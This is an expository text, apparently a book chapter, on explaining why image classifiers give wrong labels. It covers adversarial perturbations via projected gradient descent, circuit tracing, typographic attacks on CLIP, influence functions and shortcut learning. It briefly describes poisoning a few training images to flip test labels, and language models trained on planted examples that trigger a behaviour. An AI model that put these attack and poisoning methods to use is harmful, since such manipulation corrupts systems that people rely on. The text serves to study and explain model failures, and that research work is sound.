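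This makes it hard to distinguish from an adversarial example, the kind of attacked image that Hu and colleagues used. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) uses projected gradient descent, a standard way to make such images. A program computes how each pixel value affects the loss, changes every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any value that has moved too far from its original back within a fixed limit. It repeats these steps many times.

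Changing every pixel value in a photograph by one step on its scale from 0 to 255 would be invisible, but it can be enough to change the label to "cat". Suppose that a one-step change to a single value shifts the margin by 0.00002. A photograph has about 150,000 such values. If all of them move one step in the direction that favours "cat", and the effects add up, the margin falls by 3.0, almost twice the 1.55 needed to flip the label in the worked example.

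The altered photograph meets the definition of a counterfactual, and by most measures of distance it is closer to the original than any picture with a smoother muzzle. Vermeire and Martens reject such images as explanations because people can't see what has changed. Zhang and colleagues also find them unconvincing. These objections concern what people can see, but the tiny changes might still correspond to something real in the network.

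In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that the imperceptible changes that flip a network's label can contain patterns that help it classify ordinary photographs. They altered training images imperceptibly so that a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then stored that label as the correct one. Nearly all of the labels would seem wrong to a person, who might see a dog labeled "cat". A new network trained on these images alone still classified unaltered photographs far better than chance.

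The invisible changes were the new network's only source of information about cats, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. On this account, the original network uses patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. If so, an invisible change that switches the cat's label from "dog" to "cat" may add real evidence for "cat".

Two papers from 2025 trace adversarial examples to superposition, the packing of overlapping features into one layer. One of them, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explains that thresholds can suppress interference between features only while the total interference is small, and an attacker can deliberately make it large. The unwanted activations then enter the next layer, where the attacker can exploit further overlaps.

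In the earlier example of a layer with 768 dimensions, 100 features of strength 1 typically produced an interference of about 0.36, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancelled. An attacker can choose 100 features that all overlap positively. These need a strength of only 0.1 each to produce about the same interference, and 1,000 such features produce ten times as much.

On the first account, the altered picture contains faint but real evidence for "cat". On the second, the superposition account, it may contain only small amounts of many unrelated features that happen to add up. Both could be true of different images or different parts of a network. The superposition account can also fit the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, but only if the two networks arrange their features similarly enough for the new one to learn from the old one's interference. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage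 Interference Between Features in Superposition* describes it as an open question whether networks mainly suppress interference or also use it.

For an ordinary photograph that nobody has altered to fool the network, the smallest change in pixels that would correct a wrong label is a poor guide to its cause. Nearly every picture, including those the network labels correctly, has an invisible change that would flip its label, so finding one doesn't distinguish this cat from any other. An explanation has to consider only certain kinds of change, such as changes to segments, bird parts or named concepts, and find the smallest of those that flips the label. The choice of which kinds to consider is part of the explanation, since a different choice could give a different answer.

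### The changes people would make

Delaney and colleagues compared machine counterfactuals with ones that people drew. They trained a CNN to recognise handwritten digits and picked 50 images it had misclassified. They showed these to 42 computer science students, with the wrong and right labels, and asked them to edit each image to help the CNN label it correctly. They told half of the students to make the smallest possible changes. Four programs, including Min-Edit and Revise, produced counterfactuals for the same images.

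The students changed the images much more than three of the four programs did, while the fourth, Revise, made changes of a similar size. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the other students, but still larger ones than those three programs. The network gave the intended digit an average probability of 0.94 for the students' versions, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the programs' versions.

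A pilot study with five people and 30 misclassified sketches had similar results. When the network had labelled a sketch of a helicopter "mushroom", people added rotor blades, while the programs changed a few scattered pixels or found no counterfactual. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people make an image more like a typical member of the right class, instead of altering it only enough to change the label.

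Part of this difference may come from the design of the study. The students couldn't see how the network responded to their edits, so they couldn't tell when they had changed enough. Their task was to help the program, which gave them a reason to change too much rather than too little. The researchers also averaged all the drawings for each image before comparing them with the programs' results, and an average may look more typical than most of the individual drawings.

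The students were also answering a different question from the programs. A good drawing of a helicopter needs rotor blades, but a much smaller edit may have changed the network's label. Similarly, someone correcting the cat labelled "dog" might give it pointed ears and whiskers, although a slightly smoother muzzle would have been enough.

A program could connect the two answers by undoing the strokes in a person's edited image one by one for as long as the network still gives the right label. The remaining strokes would make a visible difference, and the network would give the right label only with all of them in place. Delaney and colleagues recorded every stroke, so they could run this test without collecting new drawings.

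## How features combine across layers into a wrong label

Researchers who want to explain how the network got from the pixels to "dog" look for the mechanism, which means the parts of the network that produced the label, what each part computed, and how its result affected the next part. Knowing which change would turn "dog" into "cat" doesn't explain this. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that someone claims produces a given behaviour, such as labelling certain pictures "dog".

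The worked example has so far started with three finished features. Suppose that an earlier layer contains features for "parallel dark lines", with an activation of 2.0, "broad snout" (0.5) and "whiskers" (0.8). The next layer computes

striped fur = 1.0 × lines

wrinkled muzzle = max(0, 0.8 × lines + 0.6 × snout − 0.5 × whiskers)

This gives the same activations as before, 2.0 for the fur and 1.5 for the muzzle. Multiplying the numbers along each connection shows how much it contributes to the margin of 1.55.

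| Connection | Calculation | Adds to the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Lines to wrinkled muzzle | 2.0 × 0.8 × 2.3 | +3.68 |
| Snout to wrinkled muzzle | 0.5 × 0.6 × 2.3 | +0.69 |
| Whiskers to wrinkled muzzle | 0.8 × (−0.5) × 2.3 | −0.92 |
| Lines to striped fur | 2.0 × 1.0 × (−1.3) | −2.60 |
| Sofa | 1.0 × 0.7 | +0.70 |
| Total | | 1.55 |

The lines are the cat's stripes, which continue onto its face. The network detects them correctly, then uses them as evidence for both "cat", through the fur feature, and "dog", through the muzzle feature. The error occurs when the network treats the stripes on the face as wrinkles.

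Ablating the lines sets both the fur and the muzzle to zero, which leaves a margin of 0.70, so the label is still "dog". Cutting only the connection from the lines to the muzzle lowers the margin to −1.90, and the label becomes "cat". A list of the features that the label relies on would not show why these two results differ.

### From early features to late ones

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces such connections in real networks. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer and linked the features of neighbouring layers. The importance of the link from an earlier feature u to a later feature d is the product of three numbers: how fast the output changes with d, how fast d changes with u, and how far u's activation is from its median. The calculation is the same as in the table, but in a real network the rates hold only for small changes.

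To build a circuit for one picture, the program picks the few features in the last layer that matter most for the class. It then picks the features in the previous layer that are most strongly linked to those, and repeats this step back to the first layer. For a photo of a Granny Smith apple, features for the colour green dominate layers 0 to 5. A feature for round shapes appears in layer 6 and one for round fruits in layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths combines colour and shape.

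Another circuit, for the class "freight car", combines features for containers, wheels and graffiti. ImageNet's freight cars often have graffiti, so graffiti raises the network's score for the class. The researchers found misleading features like this in seven classes, using the circuit of a single image each time, and ablated them. They then measured how well the network's scores separated pictures of the real object from pictures that showed only the misleading property. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ablation raised this separation from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

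Faithfulness here is the share of the class's score that remains when only the circuit's features are kept. Averaged over different circuit sizes, it was 94.1% for a vision transformer trained on labels, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. For circuits of randomly chosen features, it was 27% to 30%.

The evidence for the links between features is weaker than the evidence for the features themselves. When the researchers ablated a circuit's features in one layer, the activations of its later features fell by about 54% on average, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. The researchers also averaged each feature over all patches, so the circuits don't show which part of the picture activated it. A circuit for a cat labelled "dog" could therefore look the same whether the dog features responded to the cat or to something behind it.

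### A tiger cat labelled "boxer"

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, apply a similar method to a real cat that a network labelled as a dog. They build what they call an interlayer concept graph:

1. For each layer, a program collects activations from 50,000 images. It takes the vector at one position per image and favours positions that contribute more to the final logits.
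2. It sorts these vectors into groups of similar ones. The average of each group is a concept, and there are eight times as many concepts as the layer has channels.
3. For a new picture, it rewrites the vector at every position as a weighted sum of a few concepts.
4. It keeps the concepts that contribute most to the class's logit. To interpret them, people look at the image regions that produced the most similar vectors.
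5. It draws an edge from a concept in one layer to a concept in a later layer, and computes the strength of the edge with Integrated Gradients.

For step 5, the program needs a number that measures how strongly the later concept is present. Kim and colleagues use

S = u₁ · cos(x₁, v) + u₂ · cos(x₂, v) + u₃ · cos(x₃, v) + …

where v is the later concept, xᵢ is the later layer's vector at position i, and uᵢ is the weight of the concept there. The program fades in the earlier layer's activations from zero to full strength, just as Integrated Gradients fades in a photograph from a black image. The edge is the earlier concept's share of S, added up over all positions.

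Kim and colleagues find two competing routes in the mislabelled picture. One starts in the lower half of the image, where concepts such as "striped feline face" and "striped feline legs" feed a "striped feline" concept, which feeds the concepts "tiger cat" and "tiger". The other starts in the upper half and runs through "boxer dog" concepts to the class "boxer". The second route determined the label, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the network failed to resolve the conflict between the two.

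This account would explain more than a saliency map because it separates the evidence for the two classes and traces each set through the layers. How far to trust it depends on several checks.

### Testing the boxer account

Kim and colleagues tested their edges on a ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet images. They deleted a layer's concepts one by one, starting with those that had the strongest edges to a chosen concept in the next layer, and measured how well the next layer still matched that concept. They also added concepts to an empty layer. Of the attribution methods they compared, Integrated Gradients made the match fall fastest when concepts were deleted and rise fastest when they were added. Adding only the helpful concepts sometimes gave a better match than adding all of them, because other concepts weaken the chosen one.

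The deletion test is good evidence that strong edges point to concepts that matter for the next step. But it measures the match with the next concept, not the label, so it can't show that the "boxer" route produced the answer "boxer". To test that, one could set the "boxer dog" concepts in this picture to zero and run the remaining layers. If the label became "tiger cat", that would show the route was necessary for the error. The label might also become "tiger", since the cat route feeds that concept too. Kim and colleagues don't report such an experiment in their discussion of this case. They call the evaluation qualitative, don't claim formal causal identification, and list intervention tests as future work.

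The contents of the upper half of the picture also matter. Kim and colleagues write that a "boxer dog feature" was present there, which could equally mean that the picture contained a dog or that part of the cat or the background activated dog concepts. If there was a dog, "boxer" might not be a clear mistake. Otherwise, we need to know what activated the dog concepts, but the graph of this case covers only the top three layers. In the worked example, this would be like knowing that the muzzle feature was active without knowing about the lines.

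The concepts also reconstruct the activations only roughly. In the eight layers that Kim and colleagues checked, the part of the activation vector that the concepts missed was on average 37% to 69% as long as the vector. Kim and colleagues chose this method because sparse autoencoders did worse in most layers, often with errors larger than the original vector. The edges describe what the network does with the reconstruction, so any evidence for "boxer" in the missing part wouldn't appear in the graph. Passing the reconstruction through the rest of the network would show whether the label is still "boxer".

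The same paper traces how a network came to label an adversarially altered image of a border collie "sea slug". Concepts for white fur, a rounded black-and-white ear and a wrinkle-like shape together activated a "sea-slug wrinkle" concept. None of the three is wrong on its own, and Kim and colleagues attribute the error to their combination, as with the stripes that count as wrinkles in the worked example. This evidence is also qualitative.

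### Finding circuits by swapping activations

Activation patching is a common way to test a connection. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, then repeats one run while copying in selected activations from the other. If the label changes, the copied activations help explain why the network labels the two inputs differently. For example, copying the muzzle activation from the second photograph of the cat on the sofa into the run on the first photograph changes the label to "cat".

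Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use patching to find circuits in vision transformers. Their method, Vi-CD, treats the network as a graph of two kinds of parts: attention heads, which carry out self-attention in parallel and have nothing to do with the classifier's head, and the small networks that process each vector separately. Every part adds its output to a running total that later parts read, so each part has a connection to the later ones. To find the circuit for a class such as "tabby cat", Vi-CD works like this:

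1. It takes 128 photographs that the network labels correctly. For each, it also takes a copy in which a program has removed the animal and filled the gap with plausible background.
2. It goes through the connections one at a time and replaces what each carries with what it carries for the copy without the animal.
3. If the logit for "tabby cat" hardly changes, it leaves the replacement in place. Otherwise, it restores the connection.
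4. The connections that still carry the original activations are the circuit.

On a standard vision transformer, the circuits kept nearly all the accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections. The best older method needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy. However, the accuracy figure covers only pictures of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that pushed every picture towards "tabby cat" would also score well. Żukowska and colleagues report that the combined circuits of two classes can distinguish those classes, which suggests that the circuits do more than push every picture towards one label.

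These circuits are a poor guide to wrong labels because Vi-CD uses only correctly labelled photographs and keeps the background the same in both copies. If a sofa raises the score for "dog", replacing its activations with those from the other copy changes almost nothing, because the sofa is in both, so the circuit omits the sofa's connections. Żukowska and colleagues intend this, since they are looking for the path from the animal to the label. To explain a wrong label, one could instead pair the mislabelled cat with a nearly identical photograph that the network labels correctly.

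### Writing that overrides the picture

Vision-language models such as CLIP can also give a wrong label because of words in the picture. When Żukowska and colleagues wrote "orange" in large letters on ImageNet photographs, OpenCLIP labelled 57% of them "orange". When they wrote "cat", it labelled only 6% "tabby".

For 13 effective words, researchers paired each photograph that had the word written in it with the same photograph without it, and used Vi-CD to find the circuit of connections that carried the word's influence. For each part of this circuit, they calculated the average difference that the writing made to its output. They then subtracted that direction from the part's output while the model labelled new pictures.

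| | Large text, before | Large text, after | Small text, before | Small text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures labelled with the written word | 39.1% | 2.8% | 39.4% | 1.6% |
| Correct labels, pictures with writing | 34.7% | 50.0% | 34.7% | 49.1% |
| Correct labels, pictures without writing | 57.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 55.7% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers report results at the strength of subtraction that cut the attack's success by 90%. The other two rows are more informative, showing that the subtraction restored most of the lost accuracy and barely reduced accuracy on pictures without writing. Doing the same to an equal number of connections outside the circuit didn't have this effect. When the text ran along the edges of the picture, accuracy on clean pictures fell more, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

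We know what caused these wrong labels because the researchers added the writing themselves, and changing the circuit removed most of the writing's effect. This evidence is better than the evidence in the boxer case. Ordinary errors are harder to explain because nobody has a copy of the mislabelled cat image without the property that caused the mistake.

### Circuits read from the weights

The methods so far trace activations from particular images. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, also look for connections that are the same for every picture. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder. But instead of rewriting a layer's activations, it uses a few active concepts to predict what the small networks in that layer and later ones will output. After training, each concept has a fixed list of weights for what it reads and another for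 what it writes into each layer. The connection from concept s to concept t is

w(s, t) = (what s writes in the layers up to t) · (what t reads)

Two concepts can have a large w but almost never occur together, so Chen and colleagues multiply w by how often both are active. The result is a circuit for a whole class. For a single picture, they compute the connections from gradients and activations.

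To test the class circuits, researchers ablated the ten concepts with the strongest connections in each of 50 ImageNet classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, a label-trained vision transformer's from 70% to 44%, and DINO's from 76% to 62%. Ablating random concepts changed accuracy by only a few points, but this is a weak baseline because only about 35 of the 6,144 concepts are active at a time, and ablating an inactive one does little. A fairer comparison picks concepts by how often they are active together and ignores the weights. This lowered CLIP's accuracy to only 50%, compared with 22% for the strongest connections, so the weights add information.

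For single pictures, the circuits were 24.4% more faithful on CLIP than circuits built from sparse autoencoders of the same size. But like the residual replacement model, they capture self-attention only indirectly.

Chen and colleagues also tried to correct wrong labels. Waterbirds is a dataset in which waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land, so a classifier trained on it often mislabels waterbirds on land. The researchers built one circuit from pictures with water and one from pictures with land. Presumably, concepts in both circuits describe the birds and concepts in only one describe the background. Ablating the concepts found in only one circuit raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The same procedure with a sparse autoencoder reached only 53% on waterbirds on land.

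This gain may come from removing the background evidence, or the ablation may have made the classifier more likely to answer "waterbird" for any picture. Ablating the same number of random active concepts moved accuracy on the two groups to 22% and 100%, so ablation can shift the balance between the labels. To measure how much of the gain such a shift can produce, one could add a constant to the "waterbird" score until landbird accuracy also fell to 95%.

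### Reproducing the wrong answers

Faithfulness scores usually average over many inputs, most of which the network labels correctly. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that such averages can hide serious failures to reproduce the network's errors. If the network labels a cat "dog" but the circuit on its own answers "cat", the circuit is missing whatever caused the error. It may explain how the network recognises cats, but it doesn't explain this label. They therefore require a circuit to give the same wrong answers as the network, and they measure this separately from its agreement on correct answers.

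Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on language models. In one task, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, is given a sentence in which Sara and Courtney went to the hospital and Courtney gave a bone to someone. The right continuation is "Sara". The model ranked the wrong name higher in 884 of 100,000 such sentences. The researchers took one circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand and three that programs had found, and replaced all activations outside each circuit with averages. The table shows how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model.

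| Circuit | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Only two names are possible, so a coin toss would match half of the model's errors. The circuits match fewer than half because they usually give the correct name where the model gives the wrong one. By a standard measure, the circuit worked out by hand is about 96% faithful.

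Circuits may agree poorly with a model's errors because errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that had equally small margins. The hand-made circuit still agreed with 94.9% of the correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors. But closeness does seem to explain the poor agreement in some other tasks. On a set of science questions for the language model Llama, one circuit agreed with 80.0% of all correct answers, 54.9% of errors, and only 46.7% of the correct answers that were close calls. In a task about computer code, one circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers. Poor agreement on errors is therefore common in these tests but not universal.

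Giving the search program more errors to learn from helped only partly. When errors made up half of the total weight in the search, ACDC's average agreement on them rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but its agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Recovering the missing errors

Zhang and colleagues then used a program to search for attention heads that the hand-made circuit had left out. The circuit has 26 heads. Some copy a name from earlier in the sentence into the answer, and others stop them from copying the name that occurs twice. The program selected 63 additions, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence.

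On 26,000 new sentences, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's 225 errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points, although it fell by 0.85 points on another sample. Random additions of the same structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors. Adding a constant in favour of the repeated name reproduced 20%, with the same loss of correct answers. The larger circuit therefore does more than make the wrong name more likely in general.

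Patching showed how the parts added to the circuit produced 137 errors that the original circuit had not reproduced. Many of these errors depended on the object in the sentence, such as the bone. Information about the object changed the signal that normally stops the model from copying the repeated name, so the model copied it. Transferring only this altered signal to the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. Replacing the information about the object with that for "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 answers. Separately, early processing of the correct name made that name harder for later attention heads to retrieve, and transferring this effect alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

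The object is irrelevant to who receives it, just as a sofa is irrelevant to which animal is sitting on it. A circuit with only the parts needed for the right answer would not use information about the object or the sofa.

A circuit for an image classifier must also reproduce the network's errors. A circuit that outputs "cat" for the mislabelled cat can't explain the label "dog". Most published tests of vision circuits don't check this. Vi-CD scores a circuit by how often it gives the correct label, so correcting the network's mistakes wouldn't lower a circuit's score. The residual replacement model's score is an average over 1,500 random ImageNet pictures. The vision transformer with a faithfulness of 94.1% mislabels about 15% of ImageNet pictures, and its circuits could do much worse on those without lowering the average much.

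The percentages from language models can't be applied to images. The name task has two possible answers, and its fixed sentence patterns made it possible to describe the missing parts by their position in the sentence. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a circuit is much less likely to reproduce a wrong label by chance, and a cat's face can be anywhere in the picture. A test on images would also need to exclude apparent errors caused by wrong stored labels. Otherwise, it would count a circuit that agrees with the network's correct answer as reproducing a mistake.

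Zhang and colleagues think that a circuit must reproduce the network's error to explain it, but that reproducing the error is not enough. Two circuits might both output "dog" for the same cat, one because of the stripes on its face and the other because of the sofa.

### Several circuits for one label

Repeated searches for a circuit don't always find the same one. Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD several times for the same class with different photographs. The number of connections that two circuits shared, divided by the number that appeared in at least one of them, was between 0.6 and 0.8. At that level of overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each share about 75 to 89.

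Żukowska and colleagues think the differences reflect real redundancy in the network, where several overlapping circuits can do the same job. They suggest treating the result of a search as a range of plausible circuits instead of the one true circuit. Some of the variation could also come from the choice of photographs, since a connection near the threshold may stay in one run and drop out in the next.

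Redundancy can produce different circuits even for a single picture. Suppose that two connections each carry enough evidence to make the label "dog". A program that removes connections one at a time will remove whichever of the two it tries first, because the other is still there, and then has to keep the other. The order therefore determines which connection ends up in the circuit. Either circuit reproduces the error, but if an engineer repaired only the connection in one of them, the network would still label the cat "dog".

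A useful check is to remove the whole circuit from the network and see whether the evidence for the label disappears. In the residual replacement model study, doing this to a vision transformer eliminated 99.6% of the class's score on average. However, removing random features eliminated 78.1%, so a high figure on this test is weaker evidence than it seems. Keeping only the connections that appear in every run can also miss two interchangeable connections, because neither has to appear every time. To find such a pair, the program has to remove both at once.

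## Why training tied a feature to a label

In the worked example, the network counts stripes on a cat's face as wrinkles, and wrinkles as evidence for "dog". This explains the label, but not why the muzzle has a weight of 1.8 for "dog", or why the sofa, which isn't part of any animal, has a weight of 0.9.

We can ask why the network labelled this picture "dog" rather than "cat", or why training produced this network rather than one that labels the picture "cat". Each question contrasts what happened with a different alternative.

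### Same weights, different histories

Suppose two animal shelters train networks that happen to end up with identical weights. The first shelter's training set contained no cats with wrinkled muzzles, so treating wrinkles as a sign of a dog never raised the loss. The second shelter's set contained forty such cats, all mislabeled "dog". Both networks label the cat on the sofa "dog" through the same connections, with the same margin of 1.55, and they give the same output as each other for every other picture.

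We can explain how either network arrived at this label, and predict what it will do with the next photograph, without knowing its training history. If training determines what a feature represents, as some theories hold, the two muzzle features might represent different things, but they would still have the same effect on the margin.

The two shelters need different repairs, though. The first needs photographs of wrinkle-muzzled cats. The second has to correct forty labels, because if it only adds new photographs, training on the mislabeled ones will still push the weights toward the wrong label. An engineer could lower the muzzle's weight by hand in both networks without knowing either history, but the fault would probably return the next time the shelter trained a network on the same data. So a lasting repair usually depends on knowing the history, even though an explanation of one error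 can be complete without it.

### Tracing a label to training images

Researchers trace a label to the training data by asking which images, if removed, would have changed it. The direct test is to remove an image, retrain the network and check the label. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a 2025 paper, explains that doing this for every image usually takes too much computation. Zeiler and Fergus needed twelve days for one training run on one processor, so repeating it without each of ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in turn would have taken over 40,000 years.

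Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. For a training image z and a test picture x, they compute

influence(z, x) = −∇L(x) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

- **∇L(z)** is the gradient of the loss on the training image. It measures how strongly z pulls on each weight, and is close to zero if the network already labels z correctly with high confidence.
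- **H** contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how strongly the whole training set resists a change in the weights. Its inverse turns the pull into a movement, which is large in directions where the other images resist little.
- **∇L(x)** turns this movement into a change in the loss on the test picture.

The influence of z on x is the rate at which the loss on x rises as z's weight in training increases. With n training images, removing z changes the loss on x by about −influence/n.

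The loss isn't the only quantity that researchers can trace. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence for any behaviour that changes smoothly with the weights, which includes the margin. Removing z changes the margin of "dog" over "cat" by about

(1/n) · ∇margin(x) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

If this is negative, removing z moves the label towards "cat".

The choice of which quantity to trace can change the results. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes tests on language models whose training data contained planted examples that caused a particular behaviour. In one test, a simpler method based on comparing gradients ranked a planted example above an ordinary one 73% of the time when it traced the answer's margin, 55% when it traced the answer's logit, and 45% when it traced the loss on the response, which is no better than guessing.

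### Dogs, fish and four children

Koh and Liang compared two classifiers trained on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. One was Inception v3 with only its final layer retrained. The other was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, which compared images by their raw pixels. Both correctly labelled a test picture of a clownfish.

For the support vector machine, the most influential training images were those with pixels similar to the clownfish image. Among these, fish mostly helped the prediction and dogs mostly harmed it. For Inception, influence was much less related to pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs that looked nothing like the clownfish. Searching the training set for lookalikes can therefore miss influential images.

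A few images can also determine a label. Koh and Liang tried to change the labels of the 591 test pictures that Inception had labelled correctly. For each picture, they altered one training image invisibly and retrained the head, which changed the label for 57% of the pictures. With ten altered images per test picture, they changed all but one of the labels. These were deliberate attacks on a small training set, so they show what is possible rather than what usually happens. But altering ambiguous training images was especially effective, and ordinary datasets contain many ambiguous images. The image Inception was least confident about showed both a dog and a fish.

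The clownfish wasn't an error, but Koh and Liang traced real errors in another experiment, using a simple model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The training data originally included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who hadn't, so three of the remaining four had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of these predictions, each of the four children left in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The researchers could not have found this from the weights alone, because 14 of the model's 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child.

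That model was a logistic regression, which is a head without an encoder. The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that H has an inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that H has no inverse in deep networks, so their influence scores need approximations that have to be checked for accuracy.

### Predicting the outcome of retraining

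Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small CNNs, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images, and recorded each network's margin on every test image. For each test image, they then fitted one weight per training image, so that adding up the weights of the images in a training set predicts the margin of a network trained on that set.

The predictions were accurate even for groups of images that the researchers had chosen deliberately, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and actual effects of removing them. For about half of 300 test images, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images made networks get the test image wrong on average. Changing labels took fewer images than removal did, and 35 wrong labels were enough for half of the test set. For a cat that a network labels "dog", the same search could look for the smallest set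 of training images whose removal produces the right label.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, reduced the cost more than a hundredfold on average. TRAK works in five steps:

1. It treats the network as if its output changed in proportion to any change in its final weights, so that a gradient can stand in for each image.
2. It compresses these gradients, which have one entry per weight, by multiplying them by a random matrix.
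3. It applies a known influence formula for logistic regression to the compressed gradients.
4. It averages the results over several networks trained on different random subsets.
5. It sets small scores to zero.

The paper also introduced a test that later work often uses. Researchers train networks on random subsets of the data, predict each network's output by adding up the scores of the images in its subset, and measure the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. Older influence functions did poorly on this test when applied to deep networks.

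Recent methods do better under certain conditions. *MAGIC* (2025) reports correlations close to 1 after dropping a random 1% of the data, where earlier methods often stayed below 0.4. Its accuracy falls when 20% of the data is dropped, because the combined effect of many images is no longer the sum of their individual effects. The sets of 250 images that Ilyas and colleagues found are only 0.5% of CIFAR-10, but they are not random, so good results on random subsets don't guarantee the same on these sets.

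*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that follow an image's effect through the training run step by step. Most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, but engineers usually train modern networks with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each weight separately. Correcting this mismatch helped in every setting. For a CNN trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the methods' scores and the results of actual retraining rose from 0.53 to 0.79 at the lowest of three learning rates, which control the size of each step. At the highest rate, it rose only from 0.02 to 0.09, so the scores were still nearly useless.

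The remaining error also grows with the number of training steps after the image was used. This makes shortcuts harder to trace, since networks often learn them early.

Even a perfect method may not find a single explanation, because networks trained on the same images can label the same cat differently if they started from different random weights or saw the images in a different order. Park and colleagues note that the training data can't explain such differences, so TRAK averages over them. A datamodel likewise describes a typical network rather than the one that made the error. Deng and colleagues keep the starting weights and the order fixed and ask what would have happened if one training step had left out a training image. Their answer applies to that particular network and may not hold for another.

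In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead predict how the distribution of outputs over many training runs depends on the data. They found training examples that changed this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average. Suppose that without a certain photograph, "dog" always beats "cat" by a margin of 0.5, and with it, "dog" wins by 2 in half the runs and loses by 1 in the other half. The average margin is 0.5 either way, but the network only ever labels the cat correctly when the photograph is in the training data.

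Looking at the top-ranked images is no substitute for retraining without them. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), a paper about image generators, found that rankings based only on visual similarity also put plausible images at the top, but removing those images had a relatively weak effect. Small changes in the training data can also alter the rankings considerably, according to *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025).

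### Why easy features get weight first

A sofa's influence on the label usually comes from a pattern across thousands of training images, rather than from any single image that an attribution method might identify. Training turns this pattern into a shortcut. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out, partly because defining one requires comparing one feature with another. In most accounts, a shortcut is a feature that appears with the label in the training data, is easy to learn, and isn't what the label means.

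A small calculation shows why ease matters. Suppose that "background" has an activation of 4 for every dog and −4 for every cat, while "muzzle shape" has 1 and −1. Both features predict the label perfectly. With cross-entropy loss, each training step on a dog picture changes a feature's weight by

learning rate × (1 − P(dog)) × activation

Both weights start at zero, so P(dog) is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update raises the background's weight to 0.20 and the muzzle's to 0.05. For the next dog, the background adds 0.80 to the margin and the muzzle adds 0.05. P(dog) is now 0.70, so the next changes to the weights are only 60% as large. The muzzle's weight grows more slowly because the background has already reduced the loss.

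In a linear model, this head start needn't last. If some dogs appear against a typical cat background, their loss stays high and keeps pushing the weights back. Deep networks are different. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) showed this by separately varying a feature's predictivity, which is how often it agrees with the label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it.

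In one study, researchers generated artificial data with two features: a core feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that agreed up to 90% of the time. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal. They compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, since some use of the shortcut is reasonable when it helps predict the label. When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. The bias toward the more available feature was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear models.

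Hermann and colleagues also derived which of two features a simplified network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to. It is the one with the larger a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. In their data, μ is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive feature if that feature's amplification is more than about 1.24 times as large. The proof uses several approximations, so this figure is not a threshold for real classifiers.

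The same bias appeared with pictures. A ResNet-18 classified images containing a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. It relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. A sofa usually covers more of a photograph than a cat's muzzle does, so it would be more available in this sense. On Waterbirds, the networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and shrinking the background or removing its colour made them more accurate on birds in the wrong surroundings.

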